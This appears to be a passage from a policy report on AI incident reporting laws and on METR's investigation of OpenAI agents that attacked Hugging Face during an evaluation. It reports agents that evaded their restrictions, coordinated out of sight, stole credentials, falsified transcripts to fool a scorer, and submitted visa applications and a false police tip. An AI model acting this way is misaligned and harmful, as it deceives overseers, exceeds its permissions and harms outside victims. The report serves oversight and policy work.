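It is also uncertain how far the duty covers models that a company uses only internally, since the Act generally applies to models on the EU market. An internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July while the incident was under way, also took part. LawAI regards GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement as the more natural basis for a report, which should then cover the internal model too. The duty might not apply to an attack involving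 only internal models.

OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face attack. It did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents uploaded hundreds of packages to RubyGems, a code library for the Ruby programming language. Some of the packages tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks the uncertain scope of the law may be part of the reason.

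### Why the Hugging Face attack fell below California's threshold

SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition of a critical safety incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that three of its four categories require harm to have already occurred. Under SB 53, for example, a developer has to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) only if the theft leads to death or bodily injury. Another category requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

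The remaining category covers deception by a model, and has several conditions:

1. The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring.
2. This happened outside an evaluation designed to produce that behaviour.
3. The event showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena think the Hugging Face attack arguably met the first two conditions. OpenAI's agents bypassed their restrictions to steal the answers to a test, though the facts public in July did not show whether the agents had tried to hide this. The test was meant to measure hacking ability in a closed environment and, as far as the researchers know, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The condition about catastrophic risk seemed hardest to meet, because nobody was hurt and the financial losses were limited.

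California officials later said the attack did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

A more serious problem with the definition is that a developer often has to investigate an event before it can tell whether a model was deceptive or whether the risk of catastrophe has increased. Arnold and Llerena argue that incident reporting should produce this information, so it makes little sense to require the developer to have it before a report is due.

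Even a qualifying report would contain little. According to LawAI, SB 53 requires only the date, the reason the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and a "short and plain" description. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, an insurance publisher's guide to the RAISE Act, lists the same four items. A reader could not tell from these items which of the possible causes led to EchoLeak, or whether an agent's memory had been tampered with.

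The California law also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It isn't publicly confirmed whether the internal model behind the Hugging Face attack reached that threshold. As training becomes more efficient, more models with dangerous abilities are likely to fall below the threshold.

California's governor has since ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law, including a new definition that covers incidents like this one. LawAI proposes requiring a report whenever certain observable events occur, whether or not they cause harm. These include a model circumventing its developer's controls, an autonomous cyberattack, or unauthorised access to unreleased weights. This test would be easier to apply than the present one, because a company can usually establish that its agent entered someone else's computer long before it can agree with a regulator about catastrophic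 risk. The requirement would cover all of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those still in training.

### The federal government's steps in October 2026

President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, on 4 October. Within days, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted visa applications through the State Department's live website. The model was supposed to complete a practice form, but when the form failed to load, it found the live site and used that. According to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, the model submitted one application in May and 19 in August. The State Department processed none of them.

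The task force responded that AI developers had to disclose such incidents immediately and repair any harm. Polish broadcaster RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* quotes the task force calling this duty a matter of national security and "not optional". The statement specified no penalties, and UA.News notes that the coverage described no way to monitor compliance. The statement therefore looks more like a public demand than an enforceable rule.

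The task force later put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for companies to report incidents, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Jay Clayton, who leads the task force, said on 17 October that it was considering mandatory reporting. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that the task force has 120 days to make its recommendations, so they are due in early February 2027.

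On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and test advanced agents. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if no outsider is harmed. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

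The visa applications and the Hugging Face attack appear to fit this definition, but EchoLeak would not. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies treat actions caused by a prompt injection as instructed, because an attacker directed them. An incident like EchoLeak would be an ordinary cybersecurity matter, with the AI system as the target rather than the source.

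The distinction between a control incident and a cyberattack may be hard to apply when an incident is first investigated. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* relays this objection from an expert at BeyondTrust, a company that sells identity-security products. An investigator starts with an account, its permissions and a list of actions, and usually doesn't yet know why the agent acted. If the investigator finds the planted email a month later, a control incident would have to be reclassified as a cyberattack. It would be safer for companies to report the event first and classify it afterwards.

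The practices cover much more than sending a notice. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* says operators should preserve any model weights and test environments an investigation needs, and check their monitoring and shutdown systems before restarting an agent. According to Hoefer, operators should also keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct the agent's actions and analyse the root causes. These practices are much closer to what Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan recommended, but they are voluntary.

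NIST also plans to revise its general guidance on incident response. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes two possible parts, one on attacks on AI systems and one on misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions. Other work would examine what AI systems should log and how companies should share technical evidence.

Several bills in Congress could turn some of this into law, including Senator Jerry Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act and Senator Warner's Secure AI Development Act. According to *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, a post on the forum LessWrong, another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require a developer to report incidents from the day its training passes a computing threshold, even if the company has no revenue.

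### Late discovery and outside victims

A reporting deadline normally starts when a company discovers an incident, so poor monitoring can delay a report without breaking any rule. One of Anthropic's models sent a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026, and Anthropic did not notice for 72 days. Under a rule like California's, the 15-day reporting deadline would have started only then. If a customer's agent had done the same under Anthropic's default 30-day retention period, Anthropic would have deleted its copy of the logs six weeks before anyone looked for it.

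*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, gives the 72-day figure and says that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach there. The article criticises the federal practices for addressing the companies that train and test agents but not the organisations those agents break into. By its count, about half of the incidents that AI companies disclosed between July and October reached an outside party.

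An affected organisation needs different information than a regulator does. It has to know which account the agent used, what the agent changed and whether the agent still has access. It can find some of this in its own logs, which the agent's operator did not write. The article recommends that companies give every agent its own short-lived credentials and keep records of their use where the agent can't reach them. The author works in the security business and has a commercial interest in such measures, but the measures would help establish what happened even if the AI company were slow to explain.

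### Ten incidents out of how many?

Even if every company reported promptly, the number of reports would not show how often agents fail. As with complaints about shopping agents, the count has to be divided by a total to give a rate, in this case the number of runs. Ten incidents might come from a thousand runs or a billion, and none of the four items in a California report gives the number of runs.

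Companies also differ in how many incidents they detect and report. In rough terms:

reports = runs × incident rate × share detected × share reported

Suppose company A runs its agents a million times, with one incident in every 100,000 runs, and detects and reports all ten. Company B runs its agents 100,000 times, with one incident in every 1,000 runs, or 100 in total, but detects and reports only ten of them. The two companies look equally safe from their report counts, although B's agents cause incidents 100 times as often per run.

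If B then improves its monitoring and finds half of its incidents, its count will rise to 50 and it will look five times worse. Counts of accounts closed for misuse have the same flaw.

One AI company did give a denominator. Lebanon24 reports that it found six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, or about one in 23,500. Lebanon24 was summarizing an article that BeyondTrust sponsored, which is a reason for some caution. The rate is also imprecise because it is based on only six incidents. If the evaluations were independent and the company found every incident, the 95% confidence interval would run from about one in 64,000 to one in 11,000.

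The figure still would not predict the rate for agents in ordinary use. An evaluation might be a short quiz with no internet access or a hacking exercise that lasts several days. Including thousands of quizzes lowers the rate without making any agent safer. Reporting runs separately by length, live internet access, and active safeguards would be more useful.

The numerator, the number of incidents, also needs a definition. The 20 visa applications could count as one incident, because they had a common cause, or as 20, because each was a separate action. TechRadar puts the number of disclosed cases from four AI companies at roughly 30, but the author's own tally is over 80. Without common rules for counting, a regulator could not tell whether a rise in reports reflected a change in the agents or in how incidents were counted.

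### Agents with nobody to report them

The state laws rely on frontier developers to report incidents, but the developer of an open-weight model (one whose weights are public) may never learn what an agent built on it does on someone's private computer. The person running the agent may be the attacker, or may not know anything has gone wrong.

In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a summary of their memo for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, Matias and Zhang (2026) consider this gap more worrying than the escapes from testing. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models could power a worm, a program that spreads from one device to another. The worm adapted its strategy as it spread. No company would have a complete log of such an attack, and the model's developer might have none.

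New York's system will partly remedy this by letting members of the public, as well as developers, report incidents. A retailer could report that an agent had broken into its website. But the RAISE Act's definition of an incident would still exclude most such events, and the retailer might have only an unsigned request from a rented server as evidence of who was responsible.

### Proposed remedies, and the objections to them

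GovAI and the Citizens and Technology Lab begin from different weaknesses. GovAI concentrates on frontier developers and makes seven recommendations:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an action to the agent responsible.
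5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Test legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.
7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two would bring the Hugging Face attack clearly within the rules. Tracing actions to agents and preserving data would make the reports more useful, because investigators can do little if the logs have expired or nobody knows which agent acted. GovAI's brief also notes that EU rules do not require an independent investigation or the routine sharing of lessons with other developers. OpenAI's notice to the EU could therefore satisfy the law without helping another company prevent a similar escape.

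Matias and Zhang would extend incident reporting beyond frontier developers. They argue that regulators should judge risk by an agent's autonomy, its tools and where people use it, rather than by the computing power used to train its model. Companies throughout the supply chain would share the reporting. For an agent built on an open model, this could include the company that hosts it, the deployer and the operators of the tools it calls. Matias and Zhang also call for common standards for reports and post-incident analysis, cheaper ways to file, and strong rules on conflicts of interest.

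Having more reporters would make it more likely that someone reports an attack by an open-model agent, but it would also produce duplicates. If the deployer, the retailer and the bank each reported the same bad purchase, it could be counted as three incidents. A shared identifier or trace ID would help to match the reports, but an attacker would be unlikely to provide one. The Lab's proposal would reduce the gap, but it would do little about someone who runs an open model at home and never interacts with a cooperative company's systems.

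The main practical objection to reporting near misses is the workload. Suppose a developer runs its agents a million times a month, and one run in a thousand tries to reach a blocked website. If each attempt counted as a near miss, the developer would have to file 1,000 reports a month, and a serious one could easily go unread. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that excessive administrative work could cause further failures.

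Arnold and Llerena would reserve urgent reports for the most severe incidents and let companies cover many of the others in periodic reports. During an emergency, the law could require only a brief notice, with details to follow once the company has dealt with the problem. For the blocked websites, a quarterly total would take less work than thousands of separate forms, and including the number of runs would make it possible to calculate a rate.

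They also warn against requiring companies to report only what their own risk assessments find, because a company could then report less by doing fewer or weaker assessments. They propose a minimum standard for the assessments. LawAI similarly proposes that California require reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that a company cannot avoid the duty to report by failing to look. It also proposes that developers preserve evidence for five years.

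Secrecy is harder to deal with, because the most informative reports are also the most sensitive. Hoefer notes that an account of which safeguard failed, and when engineers knew, would help others prevent the next incident but could help someone suing the company. A description of a flaw can help attackers if other companies haven't fixed it yet.

But incident reports lose much of their value if they are all kept secret. California's law lets state officials pass them to the federal government but not to other developers exposed to the same failure. LawAI suggests sending those developers confidential alerts and publishing anonymised findings. In a case like EchoLeak, another company with an email assistant would need to know how the hidden instruction got past the filter, but not what was in anyone's mailbox.

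## What did the Hugging Face investigation show about logs held by the developer?

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let outside researchers read many of the agents' records. The attack is therefore the best documented serious incident in which the developer held most of the logs. OpenAI was running the agents in an internal evaluation, so it was both developer and deployer, and the records presumably contained little from its customers. A company that runs shopping agents would have another reason to refuse access, because its logs are full of people's email.

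OpenAI and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, each published a report on 26 August. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, wrote METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to METR, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym, and intended each agent to work alone. Instead, roughly 1,200 agents found one another on an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

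### What each company held

OpenAI held transcripts of each agent's actions and reasoning, the contents of the message board, and its own security alerts. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but lacked the time of each action, which even a basic software trace would include. OpenAI told METR that it did not have enough time or computing power to reconstruct these times. METR estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the current time, for example in a website's response. In tests against known times, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time, but the worst was off by about nine hours.

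Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later, more detailed timeline of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face reconstructed these actions from logs that the agents had left on an outside service they used during the attack, so much of its evidence came from neither its own systems nor OpenAI's. It might have known far less without those logs.

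Other outsiders found partial records of what the agents did. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* (2026), a sponsored article, describes 510 files that a monitoring service retrieved from public repositories. The agents had uploaded them within about eight and a half hours, a small part of an attack that lasted more than four days. In September, engineers at the startup Parse published nearly a million web links that the agents had created. DT Next's *How OpenAI’s Rogue AI Agents Tried to Trick a Robot Detector* explains that the links show what the agents attempted but not always whether they succeeded.

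None of these outside records included the agents' reasoning, which matters for establishing why they attacked. Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the solutions to the test. METR read the reasoning and concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, since many had already judged their tasks impossible. But OpenAI, which had the same transcripts, still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions.

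The two companies took four days to realise they were investigating the same event. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 20 July, while investigating a separate alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The stolen credentials linked the two investigations, as a shared trace ID might have done.

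OpenAI could have made the connection much earlier, because it had several warnings. An internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym run and found agents using an improvised board, but the on-call responders advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, responders found that someone had gained administrator access to an internal server, and they took the server offline. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the significance of the board at that time, and concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and a new board appeared the next day.

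### The request for the traces

On 25 July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish the agents' traces "so the entire research community can study what happened". He also asked for $100 million of computing power for cyber defence. In a reply quoted in The Indian Express' *‘Unprecedented event’: Hugging Face CEO demands answers from OpenAI*, OpenAI promised a technical report in the coming weeks. Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, reported on 27 July that OpenAI had agreed to neither demand.

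A technical report is a poor substitute for traces because the company that wrote it decided what matters. *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute* (Ticong, 2026) argues that traces would let researchers reconstruct events without relying entirely on the company's account. It also points out that a victim may have to replace credentials or rebuild servers before it learns what the agents took.

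The transcripts contained working attack techniques and probably stolen credentials, which were good reasons not to publish everything unedited. But these reasons don't explain all of the limits. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, citing intellectual property. METR paraphrased some of the others.

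### Six days at OpenAI

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, which covered the models involved, the agents' instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration between agents, and whether the test had contributed. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts METR read were from 7 July or later.

The agreement excluded the message boards that agents had used during training since May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. It also excluded attacks on other targets, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, and the quality of its investigation and planned fixes.

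The researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the internal model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis.

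OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except a general description of the scope and terms. METR says that, apart from redactions it notes in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

METR began with about 80 transcripts, and OpenAI added about 200 during the first visit. To find out how much was missing, METR randomly sampled 100 messages from the board and looked for the agent that wrote each one. On the second visit, 15 of the sampled messages concerned the attack, and METR could match only three of them to an agent. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

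OpenAI then supplied a much larger set, which brought the total to about 1,300. This time METR traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact actions that produced them, and identified the likely author of six more. It estimated that it now had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

METR could do this check because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events. With only the transcripts, it would have had much less basis for judging OpenAI's selection. But OpenAI supplied both records, and the second visit could easily have been the last. METR had asked for broader data on 3 August, but OpenAI initially chose to continue with what it had already provided because collecting more would take substantial time. A report published then would have been based on less than a third of the relevant activity, and would have left out the discovery, on the third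 visit, that some of the transcripts were false.

### Transcripts that the agents had falsified

METR found clear evidence of falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. In these, an agent appeared to run one command while the computer ran another. In one transcript, a command that should have printed "REAL" is followed by the output "SPOOFTEST".

Every case METR found was a small, obvious test. In the reasoning METR read, agents that discussed falsifying records talked about deceiving the automatic scorer, not people. They expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. METR understands that OpenAI had not switched on any such check.

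METR kept its main conclusions but added a warning. It thinks the true share is somewhat higher than 7%, because its automated search missed at least one known case. It also could not rule out falsification that left no trace. But METR argues that it would have expected to see some cases between crude tests and perfect concealment, and it saw none. That seems reasonable, and the message board and Hugging Face's log support the overall account of the attack. The falsified records cast more doubt on what a particular agent did at a particular moment, especially if the action affected only OpenAI's systems.

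In their August reports, OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately read, while METR says the agents altered outputs in the transcripts it received. These claims are hard to reconcile, but they could both be right if the graders and monitors read a different log from the one METR received. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking that report's claims was outside the agreed scope.

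Some activity was also missing because resets of the agents' computing environments had erased the record of an estimated 3–4% of what the agents did after finding the board, and because some transcripts ended early. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, but agents had gained administrator access to the server by 19 July and might have been able to edit or delete messages. METR thinks significant changes were unlikely, but it could not check because the transcripts from those days were out of scope.

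### Who read the transcripts

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the researchers could read only selected parts themselves. They delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

OpenAI therefore also controlled access to the tool for reading the data. METR ran twelve searches over the full set of 1,300 transcripts. If the average transcript had five million tokens, those searches would process 78 billion tokens. At OpenAI's initial limit of 40 million tokens a minute, they would take about 33 hours, most of a two-day visit. OpenAI had raised the limit to 400 million by the third visit, which would reduce the time to a little over three hours. It also switched off safety filters that had interfered with the analysis.

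One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One of the studied agents had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first had overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the board had approved the change.

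METR did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but isn't confident it would have noticed a lie. It also says the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI help. Another holder of the logs would have faced the same volume of text, though it could have used another company's model.

### Was the investigation independent?

The Indian Express's *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* objects that OpenAI dictated the terms, limited the investigation to the week of the attack, and let the researchers in for only a few days. It also notes that OpenAI's own report covers the full two months, but in less depth.

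OpenAI says it brought in METR, Redwood and other advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check and inform its own analysis. METR describes OpenAI as very forthcoming and the exercise as an excellent precedent. It notes that OpenAI extended a planned two-day visit to six days and shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts.

The complaint about time is weaker than the complaint about scope. Even with more days at OpenAI, the investigators could not have determined whether the agents had behaved similarly in May or whether OpenAI's response was adequate, because the agreement excluded both subjects.

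METR also discloses that its work depends on good relations with AI companies, and that it worried a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators after future incidents. It says this worry influenced decisions during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its substantive conclusions. The disclosure is unusually candid, but readers cannot tell which sentences would have been different. An investigator with a legal right to the records would have had less reason to worry about losing access.

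### What a full investigation would need

METR had published its view of a proper investigation in July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the access METR asked for, and the table compares that with the access it received.

| Access METR recommends | What it had in this case |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved and trying to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
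| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, covering a little over 90% of activity on the main board for one week |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searching training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed questions |
| For a deeper study, removing parts of the training data to see what changes | Outside the agreed questions |

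METR wants independent researchers to lead such investigations, or at least review them in depth. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, but a quicker, narrower one could establish the basic facts first.

The missing access matters most for claims that bear on agents in public use. OpenAI says that a model's tendency to break into other systems can fall by a factor of more than 100 when it runs with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. It also says that its present monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It bases its account of the causes partly on its own review of training records, in which the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents became more common as training went on. These claims may be true, but METR's investigation did not test them.

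Storing records outside OpenAI would have settled some of the open questions. An outside party could hold either a full copy or only hashes.

| Question | Would outside hashes settle it? | Would a full outside copy settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone change the messages or transcripts after the software saved them? | Yes, for records that a hash already covered | Yes, for records already copied |
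| Did METR receive all the relevant transcripts? | No, though they could show how many existed | Yes, if METR could search the copy |
| What did the agents do in the periods that resets erased? | No | Yes, if copying happened continuously |
| Did the commands shown in the transcripts really run? | No | No |
| Why did the models behave this way? | No | Only in part, through the recorded reasoning |

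Either arrangement would have removed most of the doubt about the copy of the message board, as long as the agents could not access the outside records. A full copy would also have let METR choose its own transcripts from the start instead of relying on OpenAI's first selection.

Neither would have exposed the falsified tool calls, because those entries were false when the software saved them. METR would have needed a separate record from the computer that ran the commands, kept where the agents could not alter it, to detect them. Hugging Face's log could confirm some commands that reached its servers, but not those that stayed inside OpenAI. METR would have needed the training data and the model to find out how training had contributed to the behaviour.

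An outside copy of the logs would have revealed the attack sooner only if someone had been reading it and had taken the warnings more seriously than OpenAI's responders did on 27 June.

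## Which observations would a simulation of many agents need?

METR's researchers wanted to know what particular agents had done during one week. Someone building an ecosystem simulation wants to know what a large population of agents would do under conditions that may never have occurred, such as a new spending rule or the sudden failure of a popular model. They need records from many companies, covering ordinary days as well as bad ones.

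No one appears to have published a specification of the telemetry that a simulation of many agents needs, so the requirements have to be worked out from the parts of the simulation.

### What a simulated market contains

Suppose a researcher wants to simulate the market for dishwashers, with shopping agents and retailers' agents. The researcher first has to decide how many agents there are, which model and version each one runs on, which tools it has and what it may do with them. The researcher then has to decide which agents deal with one another. Each agent also needs a way to respond to what it observes, either a rule the researcher writes or a call to a real language model.

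An outside event, such as a rise in wholesale prices or a payment service outage, then has to disturb the market. The researcher also needs real outcomes that were not used to build the simulation, to compare with the simulated ones. Otherwise a good match may only mean the researcher adjusted the simulation until it fitted.

| Part of the simulation | Observation needed | Proposal that could supply it | Who has it | Gap that remains |
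|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | How many are running, by model, version, tools and permissions | Agent identifiers with detailed agent cards | Deployers; developers for the model version | The drafted cards have no version field, and nobody counts agents on private computers |
| Interactions | Who contacted, paid or delegated to whom, and in what order | Activity logs with a shared trace ID | Each company, for its own part | Companies rarely share an ID, and a sub-agent can look like a new customer |
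| Responses | What an agent observed, which options it had and what it did | Activity logs that include content; experiments | Deployers | Many logs omit the content, and none cover conditions that have not occurred |
| Outside shocks | When an outage, price change or model update happened, and which agents it reached | Usage disclosure, incident reports and histories of system changes | Tool providers, model hosts and developers | Small shocks go unreported, and companies' clocks may disagree |
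| People | When users check, overrule or abandon their agents, and how businesses adapt | Approval records in activity logs; surveys | Users and businesses; deployers see some approvals | Most of this happens outside the agent |
| Outcomes | Prices, losses, failed purchases and complaints, with totals to divide by | Incident reports combined with usage disclosure | Retailers, banks and regulators | Definitions differ, and totals are often missing |

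The model version matters because agents that do the same job on different models can behave quite differently. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) tested software that learns what an agent's healthy runs look like from the telemetry of each step, such as which tool the agent called and how long it took. Dubey calibrated the software on agents running a small open model, Qwen2.5 7B, then applied it to agents running Llama 3.1 8B on matched tasks with the same tools. It distinguished failed runs from healthy ones only about as well as chance, and it raised false alarms on 75% of the healthy runs. It worked well again after recalibration on the Llama agents' own runs. A simulation that assumed both kinds of agent behave the same way would therefore be wrong about at least one of them.

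The mix of models can also change the result for a whole market. In one *Magentic Marketplace* experiment, researchers raised the number of search results each shopping agent received from three to a hundred. Consumers' total gains fell by 4.3% when the agents ran on GPT-4o and by 65.4% when they ran on Claude Sonnet 4. A regulator that simulated the wrong mix might conclude that long lists of results are nearly harmless, or that they destroy most of the benefit of having an agent. Public download counts are a poor guide to the real mix because, as Stein acknowledges, they do not show whether agents ever call the tools.

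Agents are also hard to count over time. A user might close a shopping agent on Monday and start another on Tuesday with the same instructions and memory. Chan and colleagues point out that an analyst may have to combine the logs of two such agents because the second continues the first one's work. A simulation that treated the two as unrelated would miss a planted instruction that passed from the first to the second through the memory.

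Agents' logs cover people's behavior worst. A log may record that the user approved a £385 payment, but not whether the user read the details. After fifty successful purchases, the user may start approving everything without reading it, and the log would not show the change. If the agent then buys the wrong dishwasher and the user goes back to shopping without it, the records stop. A retailer might also rewrite its product descriptions to appeal to agents, but the log would show only different text on the page.

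These changes can alter a simulation's conclusions. If users catch half of their agents' mistakes today but only a tenth a year from now, 80% more mistakes would get through, even if the agents made no more of them. Deployers could measure how often users overrule an agent and how long they take to approve a payment. To learn what people do after they stop using agents, someone would have to ask them or look at sales records.

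### An illustration: 1,000 agents that fail 1% of the time

Suppose 1,000 shopping agents each have a 1% chance of paying twice for a purchase on any given day. The average number of double payments per day is 1,000 × 0.01, or 10. If they occur independently, there will be between 4 and 16 on most days.

Now suppose that all 1,000 agents run on the same model, and that a fault in the model appears on 1% of days. Every agent fails on those days and on no others. The average number of agents failing per day is again 10 (0.01 × 1,000).

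| | Independent failures | One shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 10 | 10 |
| Failures on a typical day | About 10 | 0 |
| Worst day in a year | About 20 | 1,000, almost certainly |
| Chance that two particular agents both fail on a given day | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |

A bank could easily refund 20 double payments, but might struggle with 1,000 on the same afternoon. It could not tell which to expect from each agent's average failure rate. A short record might be even less helpful, because with the shared fault there is a 55% chance that 60 days of logs contain no failures. A researcher who relied on those logs might set the failure rate to zero.

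Real agents would probably fall somewhere in between, and even a weak connection between their failures makes a difference. For n agents that each fail with probability p, where ρ is the correlation between any two agents' failures, the standard deviation of the daily total is:

√[n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)]

The standard deviation measures how far the total typically falls from its average. With n = 1,000 and p = 0.01, the standard deviation is 3.1 if the failures are independent. A correlation of 0.01 between failures raises it to 10.4. No company would notice a correlation this weak by looking at a few of its own agents.

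A researcher needs the time of each failure to estimate the correlation, and the model version to help explain it. If 600 of the agents run version A, 400 run version B, and all the failures one afternoon are among the 600, version A is the likely cause. If agents on both versions fail together, the cause is more likely to be something they share, such as a payment service or a misleading web page. A monthly total of failures for each company would include neither the times nor the model versions.

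*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) suggests multiplying the failure rate from a simulation by a safety factor to allow for the simulation's shortcomings. This is a sensible precaution for a single agent, but it would not distinguish between the two cases above, because a factor of three would raise the average from 10 to 30 in both. The paper also warns that testing agents one at a time may miss "monoculture collapse", where many similar agents fail together.

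### An illustration: a chain through five companies

Suppose a purchase passes through five companies, and each independently shares its logs with probability p. A researcher can then see the whole chain with probability p⁵, which is about 17% if p is 0.7. For the researcher to see half of these chains in full, p would have to be about 0.87.

The visible chains would also be unrepresentative. With the same p of 0.7, a researcher would see 49% of the chains that pass through only two companies. If the market contained equal numbers of two-company and five-company chains, the short ones would outnumber the long ones by almost three to one in the data. A simulation that copied those proportions would contain too few long chains, which have more places for an instruction to get lost. The researcher could correct this by giving each visible five-company chain about three times the weight of a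 two-company one, but only if companies that share their logs resemble those that don't.

It is much easier to learn who dealt with whom. When the shopping agent contacts the retailer, both companies can record the contact, so the researcher misses it only if both withhold their logs. If p is 0.7, every contact appears in at least one shared log for about 73% of the five-company chains. The researcher could map those chains without knowing what happened inside every company, if the companies used a common trace ID.

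Real companies would not decide independently for each purchase whether to share data. If one payment company took part in nearly every chain and refused to share anything, the researcher would see almost no complete chains, however willing the others were.

### The trading records behind the flash crash

Financial researchers have already had data of this quality for one market. On 6 May 2010, the price of the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of US shares, fell sharply within minutes and then recovered. Two US regulators jointly reported that a large fund had started an automated program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. It sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. An automatic safeguard then paused trading for five seconds, after which prices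 stabilised.

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, studied records that the exchange, CME, provides to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. For each trade, the researchers had:

- account identifiers for the buyer and the seller
- the price, the quantity and the time to the nearest second
- a sequence number that put trades within the same second in order
- an order ID that linked several trades to the order they came from
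- a marker showing which side had accepted an offer already on the market

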